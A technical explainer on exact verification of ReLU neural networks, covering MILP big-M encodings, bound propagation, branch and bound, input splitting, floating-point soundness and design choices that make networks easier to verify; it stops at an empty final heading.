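# Activation and Layer Choices for Exact Neural Network Verification

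## Exact encodings of a ReLU network and what makes them slow to solve

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. A typical question is whether an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel may change by a small amount. For many common kinds of network, a solver can in principle give an exact answer, either by proving the property or by returning an input that violates it. In practice, solvers settle some networks in a fraction of a second and fail to settle others after hours. The time depends heavily on the network's design: its activation function, layers, depth, width, and the range of inputs it accepts.

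### The network and the question

A feed-forward network sends its input through a sequence of layers. In the notation of Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, slightly adapted, layer i takes the vector h of outputs from the layer before, multiplies it by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function σ to each entry:

xⁱ = Wⁱhⁱ⁻¹ + bⁱ, hⁱ = σ(xⁱ)

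Here h⁰ is the network's input, and the entries of xⁱ are the pre-activations of the neurons in layer i. The hidden layers of a ReLU network use the rectified linear unit, σ(x) = max(0, x), and the last layer usually has no activation function. Convolutional layers fit the same description because they are matrix multiplications in which many weights are zero and others repeat.

Without activation functions, the network would reduce to one matrix multiplication and one addition. With ReLUs, each neuron either outputs its pre-activation unchanged (on) or outputs 0 (off), and the network reduces to that form again once every neuron's state is fixed. A ReLU network is therefore a piecewise-linear function. Its domain splits into finitely many polyhedral pieces, and on each piece the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. With N neurons there are 2ᴺ conceivable on/off patterns,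 although many of them match no input.

A verification query consists of an input region and a condition on the output. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines the query as whether the network maps any input in the given region into a region of undesired outputs. Both regions are usually described by linear inequalities. The answer "satisfiable" comes with such an input, called a counterexample, while "unsatisfiable" means that none exists and the property holds. For robustness of an image classifier, the input region is the box of all images within ε of a given image in every pixel, and the undesired outputs are those where some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one.

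The query can conveniently be reduced to one number. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) append a last layer that computes the margin by which the condition holds (for "c·output > d", the quantity c·output − d). The property is true exactly when the minimum margin over the input region is positive. Properties that combine several inequalities with "and" or "or" can be reduced the same way, but they need extra layers that take maxima.

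Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or returns a true counterexample. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown". It never proves a false property, but it leaves some true ones unproved. In practice, a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some queries open, but unlike an incomplete verifier, it can resolve more of them if given more time.

### One neuron as four inequalities

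A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and solvers handle very large ones well. It cannot represent a ReLU exactly because the ReLU's graph has a bend. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers, can encode the ReLU exactly.

Take one neuron with pre-activation x and output y, and suppose that x is known to lie between bounds l and u, with l < 0 < u. Either the neuron is off, with x ≤ 0 and y = 0, or it is on, with x ≥ 0 and y = x. The inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x hold both ways. What is missing is a ceiling on y, and the ceiling differs: y ≤ 0 when the neuron is off, y ≤ x when it is on. The remedy is a binary variable a, equal to 0 for off and 1 for on. Each ceiling gets an extra term that vanishes when the ceiling should apply and otherwise lifts it high enough to do no harm. The result is the big-M encoding,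 named after the large constants in those terms. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use this form:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)
- a ∈ {0, 1}

If a = 0, the third line becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and the second line then forces x ≤ 0. The fourth line only repeats the bound x ≥ l. If a = 1, the fourth line becomes y ≤ x, which together with the second gives y = x, and the first then forces x ≥ 0. The third line only repeats the bound x ≤ u. Conversely, every x between l and u, paired with its true output, satisfies all the lines for at least one value of a. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves this equivalence and shows that one copy of the encoding per neuron, together with the linear equations of the layers, describes the whole network exactly, provided that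 every bound is valid on the input region.

If u ≤ 0, the neuron is off everywhere in the input region, and the equation y = 0 replaces the binary variable and the inequalities. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on everywhere, and y = x replaces them. Neurons in either case are called stable, and those with l < 0 < u are called unstable. The encoding therefore needs one binary variable per unstable neuron, and the number of unstable neurons depends on the network, the input region and the quality of the bounds.

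The constants also affect how far the solver's first approximation can be from the true output. A MILP solver begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1 instead of only whole numbers, which leaves an ordinary linear program called the LP relaxation. Suppose l = −1, u = 3 and x = 0, so the true output is 0. The upper limits on y are then y ≤ 3a and y ≤ 1 − a, which meet at a = 0.25, where the relaxation allows y = 0.75. If we know only looser bounds for the same neuron, l = −10 and u = 30, the limits at the same input become y ≤ 30a and y ≤ 10(1 − a). These also meet at a = 0.25, but the relaxation now allows y = 7.5.

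In general the error at x = 0 is −lu/(u − l), and this is the largest error anywhere in the range. Eliminating a from the two ceilings gives

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

which is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x it bounds a triangle, and the relaxation permits every point in it. As a description of y in terms of x alone the triangle cannot be improved: it is the convex hull of the bent graph, the smallest convex set that contains it. (Tighter relaxations do exist for a neuron taken together with all the inputs that feed its pre-activation.) How closely the relaxation follows the true function is the tightness of the encoding. A surplus of 0.75 may look harmless, but the next layer multiplies it by its weights and adds it to the surpluses of every other unstable neuron.

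### Where the bounds come from

The cheapest source of bounds is interval arithmetic, which moves through the network layer by layer as if the values in the previous layer varied independently. If the previous outputs h lie between vectors p and q, then the pre-activations Wh + b lie between

W⁺p + W⁻q + b and W⁺q + W⁻p + b

where W⁺ keeps the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A positive weight reaches its lowest contribution at the low end of its input and a negative weight at the high end. Applying max(0, ·) to both bounds carries them through the ReLU.

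When the input region is a box, the inputs vary independently, so interval arithmetic gives the best possible bounds on the first layer. It loses information in later layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example. Two inputs v and w lie in [−1, 1]. One layer computes v + w and v − w, and the next adds the two results. The sum is 2v, which lies in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic bounds v + w and v − w by [−2, 2] each, then adds these intervals as if the two values were independent and gets [−4, 4]. These losses compound across layers. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced a tighter method with interval arithmetic for some intermediate layers of benchmark networks with 256 neurons per layer, the final bounds moved by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

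Linear programs give much better bounds. For each neuron, the verifier takes the LP relaxation of all earlier layers and solves it twice, once to minimise the neuron's pre-activation and once to maximise it. This is one form of bound tightening, which means auxiliary optimisation before the main solve. The constraints encode the fact that v + w and v − w share their inputs, so the false range [−4, 4] never arises. The drawback is that every neuron requires two linear programs, which grow with depth.

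Tjeng and colleagues avoid most of that price with a simple observation. Once a neuron is provably stable, a sharper bound adds nothing to its encoding. Their verifier therefore tries interval arithmetic first and turns to linear programs only for neurons that remain unstable. They measured what this and other choices contribute on a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits, itself trained to be robust, with pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages per image were:

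| How the verifier obtained its bounds | Time on bounds (s) | Time on main solve (s) | Search nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic first, linear programs where still useful | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.91 |
| Linear programs throughout | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.91 |
| Bounds valid for all possible images, instead of only the allowed changes to this one | 1.49 | 56.47 | 649.63 |

The last row excludes about an hour of one-off computation for bounds that are reused for every image. With loose bounds, the main solve took about 700 times as long on the same network, images and property. These timings are from 2017, on ordinary processors and one easy network, so other setups could give a different ratio. The triangle does suggest, though, that looser bounds would make the solve slower.

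Linear bound propagation, which most fast verifiers now use, lies between the two extremes. Its best-known form is CROWN, which bounds the ReLU of each unstable neuron above by the top edge of the triangle and below by a line λx, with λ between 0 and 1. Working backwards from the output, CROWN replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, according to the sign of its coefficient, until it has a linear function of the network's input that never exceeds the true output. Minimizing that function over a box needs no solver, because each input can be set to whichever end of its range makes its term smallest. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes λ by gradient ascent to raise the bound. These steps all use matrix multiplication, so they run well on graphics processors (GPUs).

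### Branch and bound

A relaxation that gives a positive lower bound on the margin proves the property at once. Otherwise the verifier has to divide the problem. Branch and bound, as Bunel and colleagues set it out, keeps a list of open sub-problems, which at the start holds only the original query, and repeats the following steps:

1. Take a sub-problem from the list and split it into cases. Usually this means neuron splitting, which fixes one unstable neuron to "on" in one case and "off" in the other. The alternative, input splitting, cuts the input region into smaller boxes.
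2. For each case, run the network on some promising input. If the margin there is zero or negative, this input is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. For each case, compute a lower bound on the margin from a relaxation. If the bound is positive, no counterexample can hide there, so discard the case.
4. Put the remaining cases on the list. If the list is empty, the property is proved.

Neuron splitting always terminates, because a case in which every neuron is fixed is a linear program with no relaxation error. With k unstable neurons there are at most 2ᵏ such cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect any method to avoid exponential growth on every network. Verification is feasible only because good bounds discard cases near the top of the tree, along with everything beneath them.

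A toy network from Bunel and colleagues illustrates how bounding and splitting interact. It has two inputs, each in [−2, 2], whose sum is s. Its two hidden neurons have pre-activations s and −s, and its output is minus the sum of their outputs. The claim to prove is that the output always exceeds −5. The claim holds with a margin of 1, because the output equals −|s|, which is never below −4.

Interval arithmetic finds that both pre-activations lie in [−4, 4], so each neuron outputs at most 4 and the network outputs at least −8, which is too weak a bound to prove the claim. Splitting on the first neuron proves it in two cases. If the neuron is on, then s ≥ 0, the second neuron is off, and the output is −s, which is at least −4. If it is off, the same argument holds with the two neurons' roles swapped. The LP relaxation proves the claim without splitting. Its upper bounds on the two neurons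 are (s + 4)/2 and (4 − s)/2, which add up to 4 for every s, so the output is at least −4. In a network with thousands of unstable neurons, replacing branching steps with a tighter relaxation in this way determines whether the search visits a handful of cases or runs out of time.

A general MILP solver searches a tree in which each node is an LP relaxation with some of the binary variables fixed. If the solver finds that this linear program has no solution with an undesired output, it closes the node. If the solution has whole-number values for all the binary variables, it describes a real run of the network and is therefore a counterexample. Otherwise, the solver picks a binary variable with a fractional value, such as 0.25, and creates two child nodes, one with the variable fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1. The approach is general and benefits from decades of work on solvers,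 but every node requires solving a linear program whose size grows with the network.

Specialised verifiers do less work per node and process many more nodes. The leading example is α,β-CROWN, which bounds each node by linear bound propagation. A split such as "this neuron is on" adds the constraint x ≥ 0. The verifier includes this constraint in the propagation through a multiplier β, which it adjusts together with the slopes, so it never calls a linear programming solver at the nodes. Every node goes through the same matrix operations, so a GPU can process nodes in large batches, tens of thousands at a time according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). Memory then becomes the bottleneck. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that during branch and bound, this was due more to the adjustable slopes, which the verifier stores for each neuron, than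 to the network's weights.

Other recent gains come from reducing wasted search. Elsaleh and colleagues record combinations of on/off choices found to be impossible and reuse them in later, narrower queries on the same network, which made some verification tasks up to 1.9 times faster. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) tightens the bounds on intermediate layers during the search as well as before it. Its developers, who also build α,β-CROWN, report that it cut problem size and running time by more than half for one family of control problems, in their entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

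The following year's competition is the best guide to how the methods now perform. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest tools again combined linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. It still uses a MILP solver for smaller networks, after computing tight bounds itself, and the runner-up, vibecheck, also includes MILP solving. The high score does not mean the problem is solved, since participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track and many instances are easy. One of the benchmark designers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about six image classifiers trained for robustness, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, and 2,994 (about 5%) timed out.

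### Size and tightness

Design choices affect the running time of all these methods mainly through the size of the problem and the tightness of its relaxation. Size is the number of binary variables in the MILP or, for a specialised verifier, the number of cases that may remain to be split. A tighter relaxation can close a case earlier. Narrower bounds improve both, because they shrink the triangles of unstable neurons and make some of those neurons stable. Other choices can improve one and worsen the other, for instance by replacing one awkward function with several simple ones.

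Raw neuron counts are a poor guide to either. In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues could verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely because most of those neurons were stable on the small input regions in question. ACAS Xu is a long-standing benchmark of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. All 45 have the same layout, with only five inputs and 300 neurons in six layers, but according to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances never finished.

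The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates the effect most cleanly. It takes an existing network and property and rewrites the network so that stable neurons become unstable but the network still computes exactly the same function. It is meant to make easy instances hard again, and it allows three times the original time limit for the rewritten ones. Since the function and the truth of the property stay the same, any added difficulty comes entirely from how the network represents the function. This suggests that designers should also be able to do the reverse and represent the same behaviour, or nearly the same, in a form that is easier to verify.

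### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

"Exact" in this field normally means exact for the network as a function on the real numbers. A deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it rounds the result of every operation. Two software libraries may compute different outputs for the same network because they may add numbers in different orders, and (a + b) + c can round differently from a + (b + c).

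Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, use the SoftSign activation function, x/(1 + |x|), to show how real and floating-point arithmetic can differ. SoftSign never decreases over the real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. A proof that it never decreases is therefore correct for the real numbers but does not hold for the program. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked two verifiers by using such discrepancies to find inputs that contradicted their results. The verifier's own arithmetic is a second source of error, since MILP solvers also compute in floating point and accept small violations of their constraints.

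Rounding error matters more when the margin is small. If the smallest margin over the region is 1 and rounding shifts outputs by a millionth, the proof still holds for the deployed network. But if the solver reports a minimum barely above zero, the proof is unreliable without a bound on the rounding error, which most exact verifiers do not compute.

The competition has tightened its rules on counterexamples. The organisers previously accepted inputs that met the specification only within a tolerance, so a proof and a "counterexample" could both count as correct for the same query. Since 2026 the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network themselves in a fixed software environment. If the output meets the violation condition only to within 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede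 that borderline cases, though now reproducible, still depend on the implementation. They also count 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the well-placed tool NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN. They do not break these down by cause, so rounding may explain few of them, but even a "complete" verifier can have bugs.

A more ambitious idea is for verifiers to produce proofs that a small, separate program can check. Gokavarapu describes such proofs for linear constraints. To certify that a case contains no counterexample, a verifier only needs to list nonnegative multipliers for the inequalities that make their weighted sum a contradiction of the form "0 ≤ a negative number". If the multipliers are fractions, a checker can confirm the sum in exact arithmetic, however the solver found them. Ladner and colleagues list requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal of the competition. The proofs would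 remove the need to trust the solver, but they would still apply to the network as defined over the real numbers.

A proof about the deployed program has to account for its rounding. PyRAT, which placed third in the 2026 competition, keeps its bounds sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) pursues the same goal by limiting how fast the outputs can change with the input, and finds a larger gap between theory and execution at 16-bit precision. The most direct option is to verify the source code. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% and wrong on 3%, and left the rest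 undecided. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. For networks of useful size, the realistic option is still a proof about the real-number function, ideally with a comfortable margin.

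## Bounded inputs and the size of the region to be checked

Every constant in the big-M encoding goes back to the limits on the network's inputs. Suppose that input i may lie anywhere between cᵢ − rᵢ and cᵢ + rᵢ. A first-layer neuron with weights wᵢ and bias b then has a pre-activation between m − R and m + R, where

m = Σ wᵢcᵢ + b and R = Σ |wᵢ|rᵢ

These two limits are the neuron's l and u, and the bounds for all later layers follow from them.

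If one input has no limit, R is infinite for every neuron that uses it, so there is no finite number to put in the encoding. A guessed constant can be too small or too large. Suppose a modeller writes l = −100 for a neuron whose pre-activation can reach −500. At x = −500, setting a = 0 requires 0 ≤ −400, and setting a = 1 requires an output that is at least 0 and at most −500. Both are impossible, so the encoding excludes this input and the solver may "prove" a property that fails there. A constant that is far too large is mathematically valid but can cause numerical errors. If the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as close enough to zero and u is 100,000, the upper bound u·a is 1, so a neuron that should output 0 can output 1. Linear bound propagation doesn't use these constants, but it also needs finite ranges because its last step sets each input to one end of its range.

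The benefit of a smaller region follows from the same formulas. A neuron is unstable exactly when |m| < R, and its largest relaxation error, −lu/(u − l), equals (R² − m²)/(2R). The earlier example with l = −1 and u = 3 has m = 1 and R = 2, so its error is 0.75. Doubling every input range around the same centre gives R = 4 and an error of 1.875. Halving the ranges gives R = 1, which makes the neuron stable and removes its binary variable.

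### A box around one input or the whole valid range

Local robustness concerns only the small box of inputs within ε of a given input. For their digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues also required each pixel to stay between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, a pixel can cover at most a fifth of its full range, and a completely black pixel only a tenth. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the box fills less than one part in 10⁵⁴⁷ of the space of valid images. On average, only 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs in the network from the previous section's ablation remained unstable in such a box, and the bounds alone ruled out 6.6 of the ten digits as possible answers.

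A global property concerns every valid input, or at least a large and meaningful part of the range. Local robustness can't be required everywhere, because any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary between answers, and a tiny perturbation can change the class of inputs near it. Global properties therefore tend to come from control, where the designer can state a rule for all states. For example, a collision-avoidance system should not advise a turn when the other aircraft is far away and slow, or a controller should always bring a drone closer to hovering.

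A global proof can be finished before deployment, but a local proof holds for only one input at a time, so researchers usually repeat it over a test set and report the share of images that pass. They can also repeat the query with different values of ε to search for the largest one at which the network's answer stays the same.

How quickly difficulty rises with ε depends on how the network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues widened the box for the digit classifier, whose training had targeted ε = 0.1, and the number of unstable neurons jumped just beyond 0.102. Two other networks showed a more gradual rise. The same layout trained for larger perturbations stayed easy to verify:

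| ε in training and verification | Unstable neurons (mean) | Mean time (s) | Error on unperturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 3.5 | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 116 | 7.3 | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | 151 | 5.1 | 11.4% |
| 0.4 | 173 | 5.1 | 26.1% |

So a wider region need not cost the solver much if the designers train for it. They pay in accuracy instead.

### The same query with worse constants

The ablation by Tjeng and colleagues separates the region that the user asks about from the region behind the constants. All three versions of the verifier below answered the same query, with pixel changes of up to 0.1 and a limit of 1,200 seconds on the main solve:

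| Constants in the encoding | Mean total time (s) | Mean search nodes | Median search nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate l and u, valid for the perturbation box | 3.52 | 1.91 | 0 | 0% |
| Separate l and u, valid for the whole pixel range | 57.96 | 649.63 | 65 | 0.47% |
| One symmetric constant per neuron | 4,598.15 | 1,279.06 | 105 | 3.0% |

At these averages, 10,000 test images would take about ten hours, a week and a year and a half.

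In the second version, the main solve still confined the image to the small box, but taking the constants from the wider range was enough to cause the slowdown. Many neurons that never change state inside the small box do so somewhere in the full range, so they received binary variables. The wider triangles also loosened the relaxation at each search node. Reusing one set of bounds for every image saved only about two seconds per image.

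The third version replaced l and u by −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. This discards information about which side of zero the neuron's input is on. A neuron with l = 2 and u = 4 is always on, but the range from −4 to 4 makes it look unstable. A neuron with l = −10 and u = −1 always outputs 0, but with M = 10 the relaxation allows an output of 4.5 at x = −1. Even for an unstable neuron, such as the one with l = −1 and u = 3, the largest error doubles from 0.75 to 1.5.

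Most of the added time in the third version, 4,465 of the 4,598 seconds, was spent computing bounds before the search began, probably because loose encodings of the earlier layers left fewer later neurons provably stable, so the verifier had to solve many more linear programs. The main solve also slowed, from 0.08 to 133 seconds. Separate bounds have since become standard, so the slowdown from symmetric bounds is now mainly a risk for people who write the encoding by hand.

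### Cutting the input region into smaller boxes

A verifier can create smaller regions, which may be easier to check, by input splitting, usually by halving the box along one input. Bunel and colleagues point out that narrowing the inputs tightens the bounds in every layer, whereas neuron splitting, which fixes one neuron's state, may not tighten the bounds in earlier layers. One input split can make many neurons stable at once. Verifiers commonly split the longest side of the box or the input whose split is expected to improve the final bound the most.

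The difficulty is the number of cuts. Halving each of d inputs once produces 2ᵈ boxes, which is 32 for five inputs and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a digit image. A verifier need not cut every input, but a single cut achieves little when there are many inputs. If all inputs contribute equally to R, halving one reduces R by a fraction 1/(2d), which is 10% for five inputs and 0.06% for 784.

The toy network from the previous section outputs −|s|, where s is the sum of two inputs in [−2, 2]. Splitting one neuron into two cases is enough for interval arithmetic to prove that the output exceeds −5. Input splitting needs a cut along each input. After a cut along the first input only, the box with that input in [0, 2] and the second in [−2, 2] has s in [−2, 4], which gives an output bound of −6. Cutting the second input as well produces four boxes, each with a bound of −4, which proves the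 claim. If s is instead the sum of ten such inputs and the claim is that the output exceeds −21, neuron splitting still needs only two cases. Input splitting at midpoints has to cut all ten inputs, producing 1,024 boxes, because each cut raises the bound by only 2 and the bound must rise from −40 to −20.

Real networks with few inputs and hundreds of neurons reverse this advantage. Neuron splitting may face 2³⁰⁰ combinations in the worst case, while input splitting works in five dimensions however many neurons there are. However, input splitting is not guaranteed to finish. If the true minimum margin is positive, relaxation errors shrink with the boxes and the search eventually ends, but if the minimum is exactly zero, the cuts can continue forever without proving the property or hitting the exact point where it fails.

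### Measurements of input and neuron splitting

Tool developers broadly agree on when to split inputs and when to split neurons. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls input splitting intractable for applications such as image classification and splits ReLUs instead. According to the tool descriptions collected by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once. These choices are good evidence of what works in practice, but they aren't a controlled comparison, because the tools also differ in many other ways.

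*Clip-and-Verify* provides measurements on both sides of the divide. For input splitting, it uses bounds that verify only part of a box. Suppose that the inputs v and w both lie in [0, 1], and bound propagation shows that the margin is at least v + w − 0.5. The bound is negative at (0, 0), so it doesn't verify the whole box, but it does verify every point with v + w > 0.5. Any counterexample must therefore have both v and w at or below 0.5, so the verifier can shrink the box to a quarter of its area without creating any new cases. A form of clipping that takes more computation also uses the inequality to tighten the bounds of individual neurons.

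The counts below are totals over three benchmarks with input splitting. The lsnc benchmark asks for stability proofs about a neural drone controller, and the times compare the two forms of clipping:

| Benchmark | Boxes without clipping | Boxes with full clipping | Time, shrinking boxes only (s) | Time, full clipping (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.15 million | 1.53 million | 150 | 169 |
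| lsnc | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 98 | 84 |
| nn4sys | 4.44 million | 2.14 million | 1,166 | 2,846 |

Full clipping does more work on each box, so examining fewer boxes did not always save time. It helped most clearly on hard cases. On one ACAS Xu instance, the verifier examined 5.5 million boxes in 19 seconds without clipping, and full clipping reduced this to 112,000 boxes and under 4 seconds. Another instance timed out without clipping and took about 7 seconds with it.

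For image networks, *Clip-and-Verify* used neuron splitting. On the cifar100 benchmark, successful proofs took an average of 1,536 sub-problems without clipping and 153 with it. With 1,536 boxes, input splitting could halve only ten of the 3,072 inputs in these colour images once each. It therefore seems unlikely to compete there, although this is not a direct test.

A problem with few input dimensions can still be hard to verify. One example from the same work is proving stability for a simulated drone with six state variables, moving in a plane, over a large range of positions and speeds. Without clipping, the verifier did not find a proof within three days. With full clipping, it finished in 22 hours after processing 1.1 billion boxes.

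In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) found a similar benefit from removing inputs already proved safe. Their verifier, part of CORA, describes the possible inputs and outputs with shared variables, so it can translate a condition on unsafe outputs into a condition on the inputs. This cut the average number of sub-problems on ACAS Xu from 1,611 to 652. The slowest iteration took more than twice as long, but the longest verification time fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. The share of ACAS Xu instances solved stayed at 99.5%, while on a benchmark of sentence classifiers it rose from 80.8% to 89.2%.

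Another way to speed up verification is to spend less time on each box. Input splitting bounds the same network many times, so *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) generates code specialised to that network once and reuses it for every box. On networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons, this code computed CROWN-style bounds about 8.5 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN is built on.

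The closest thing to a controlled test of where to split comes from networks that steer a physical system over many time steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compared splitting only the initial state with allowing splits in later states as well. With the same budget of 96 sub-problems, the second method enclosed the final states 1.4 to 1.7 times as tightly and took 15 to 25% more time. The later states are not neurons, so this doesn't settle the question for a single network, but it suggests that splitting only the input can waste effort when the looseness arises further along. Dimension was also an imperfect guide to difficulty, since the verifier handled an aircraft model with 12 state variables but not a spacecraft-docking problem with four.

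### Choosing inputs with verification in mind

The easiest design decision is to give every input a documented, finite range. Physical limits often supply one, such as a vehicle's top speed or a sensor's reach. Software can enforce the range by clipping each reading before it enters the network. A proof over that range then covers any number the sensor returns, including a faulty one, because the network only receives values within the range. Clipping before the network adds no neurons to the encoding, unlike clipping inside it.

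Normalisation, which shifts and rescales inputs to a standard range such as [−1, 1], does not tighten the relaxation used in verification. If an input's range shrinks tenfold and its weights grow tenfold to compute the same function, every product |wᵢ|rᵢ is unchanged, and so are R and all later bounds. Narrowing the physical range of the inputs does tighten the relaxation. Normalisation may still help training and keep the solver's numbers at similar scales.

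Known relations between inputs can remove impossible combinations. A box over two speed sensors on the same vehicle includes cases where one reads zero and the other reads full speed. If the designer can guarantee a maximum difference between the readings, two linear inequalities express that limit, and a MILP solver accepts them directly. Verifiers based on bound propagation work most naturally with boxes, but they can also use these inequalities through clipping.

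When the verifier splits the input region into boxes, removing an input feature reduces the number of boxes more than narrowing its range does, because it removes a dimension. Dividing each range into ten pieces gives 10 million boxes with seven inputs and 100,000 with five. Only training and testing can show whether the network can do its job without the feature.

Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels reduces a 28 × 28 image of a digit from 784 inputs to 196. If each original pixel changes by at most ε, each average also changes by at most ε, so a robustness proof for the smaller image also holds for the original. At least one autonomous-navigation network built for exact verification takes images reduced in size as input. Even 196 inputs are far too many for input splitting, so the benefit must come from a smaller first layer and perhaps a smaller network after it.

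ACAS Xu, which advises a drone on how to avoid another aircraft, shows how extensively a designer can divide a task among networks. Its policy depends on seven quantities. Five are inputs to the networks: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two are the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values. Each of the 5 × 9 = 45 combinations has its own network, with 50 ReLUs in each hidden layer and five outputs that score the possible advisories.

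The networks replaced a lookup table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for the intended avionics hardware. The table was divided among 45 networks because a small network for one slice runs faster than a large network for all of it. This also happened to make verification easier. Forty-five networks of 300 neurons have at most 45 × 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns between them, while one network with the same 13,500 neurons could have up to 2¹³⁵⁰⁰. A single network might need fewer neurons, so this comparison may overstate the saving, but the work for separate proofs adds up, whereas in a joint proof it may multiply. Separate proofs can also run in parallel, and changing one network doesn't invalidate the proofs for the other 44.

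### What lies outside the region

A local robustness proof covers only a small region around one input, which leaves out almost all possible inputs. Verified accuracy on a test set therefore describes only images like those in the set. It also depends on the kind of change that the box describes. A person would hardly notice a digit moving one pixel to the side, but the move can turn black pixels white. That is a change of 1.0, far outside a box that allows each pixel to change by at most 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues could handle other kinds of change, such as blurring, if linear inequalities described the resulting images, but they left open how to define the set of all images that look the same to a person.

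Clipping guarantees that the network receives a value within the permitted range, but that value may still be wrong. If a distance sensor fails and returns zero, the proof covers the network's response to zero, even though the true distance may be different. Alternatively, a monitor can reject readings outside the verified range and hand control to a simpler system, but that system needs its own safety argument. Dividing a task among several networks also adds logic that the individual proofs don't cover. In ACAS Xu, other software selects one of the 45 networks based on the current situation, and an error there could apply a correctly verified network to the wrong case. Successive advisories also change the aircraft's path and may come from different networks, so proving that no collision occurs requires a model of the aircraft's motion as well as proofs about each network.

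## Neurons with many inputs and the looseness of the standard encoding

The triangle of the big-M relaxation is the tightest description of a neuron's output in terms of its pre-activation x alone. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) also prove in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* that, for a neuron with one input, every corner of the LP relaxation has a = 0 or a = 1. But most neurons add up dozens or hundreds of bounded inputs, and for these the same encoding allows outputs that a tighter relaxation would exclude.

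Their example has two inputs, h₁ and h₂, each between 0 and 1, and the pre-activation x = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5, so l = −1.5 and u = 0.5. At (1, 0) the pre-activation is −0.5 and the true output is 0. The encoding's two upper bounds at this point are y ≤ 0.5a and y ≤ 1 − 1.5a. They meet at a = 0.5, where the relaxation allows y = 0.25. The convex hull of the neuron's graph over the square allows only y = 0 at (1, 0), because every point in the hull is an average of true input-output pairs, and (1, 0) is a corner of the square, so it is not an average of other inputs.

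Any convex relaxation must allow an output of 0.25 at the input (0.5, 0.5), because that input lies halfway between (0, 0), where the output is 0, and (1, 1), where the output is 0.5. The inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) both have x = −0.5. The big-M encoding treats all inputs with the same pre-activation alike, so it also allows 0.25 at (1, 0). Linear bound propagation uses the same triangle and has the same weakness.

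The gap can grow with the number of inputs. Take an even number n of inputs, each between −γ and γ with weight 1. When half are at γ and half at −γ, they cancel and the true output is 0. This point is again a corner, so the hull allows only 0, but the big-M relaxation allows values up to γn/2. With γ = 1, the gap is 1 for 2 inputs, 8 for 16 and 392 for 784.

This growth depends on the weights staying the same size as n increases. In the previous section's notation, the gap is R/2, where R is the sum of each weight's size times half its input's range. If every weight has size 1/√n, as is typical when training starts, the gap for 784 inputs is 14 instead of 392. With weights of size 1/n, the gap doesn't grow with n. The hull is also loose at the centre of the box, where it too allows γn/2, because the centre is the average of the all-γ and all-(−γ) corners.

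### The inequalities of the convex hull

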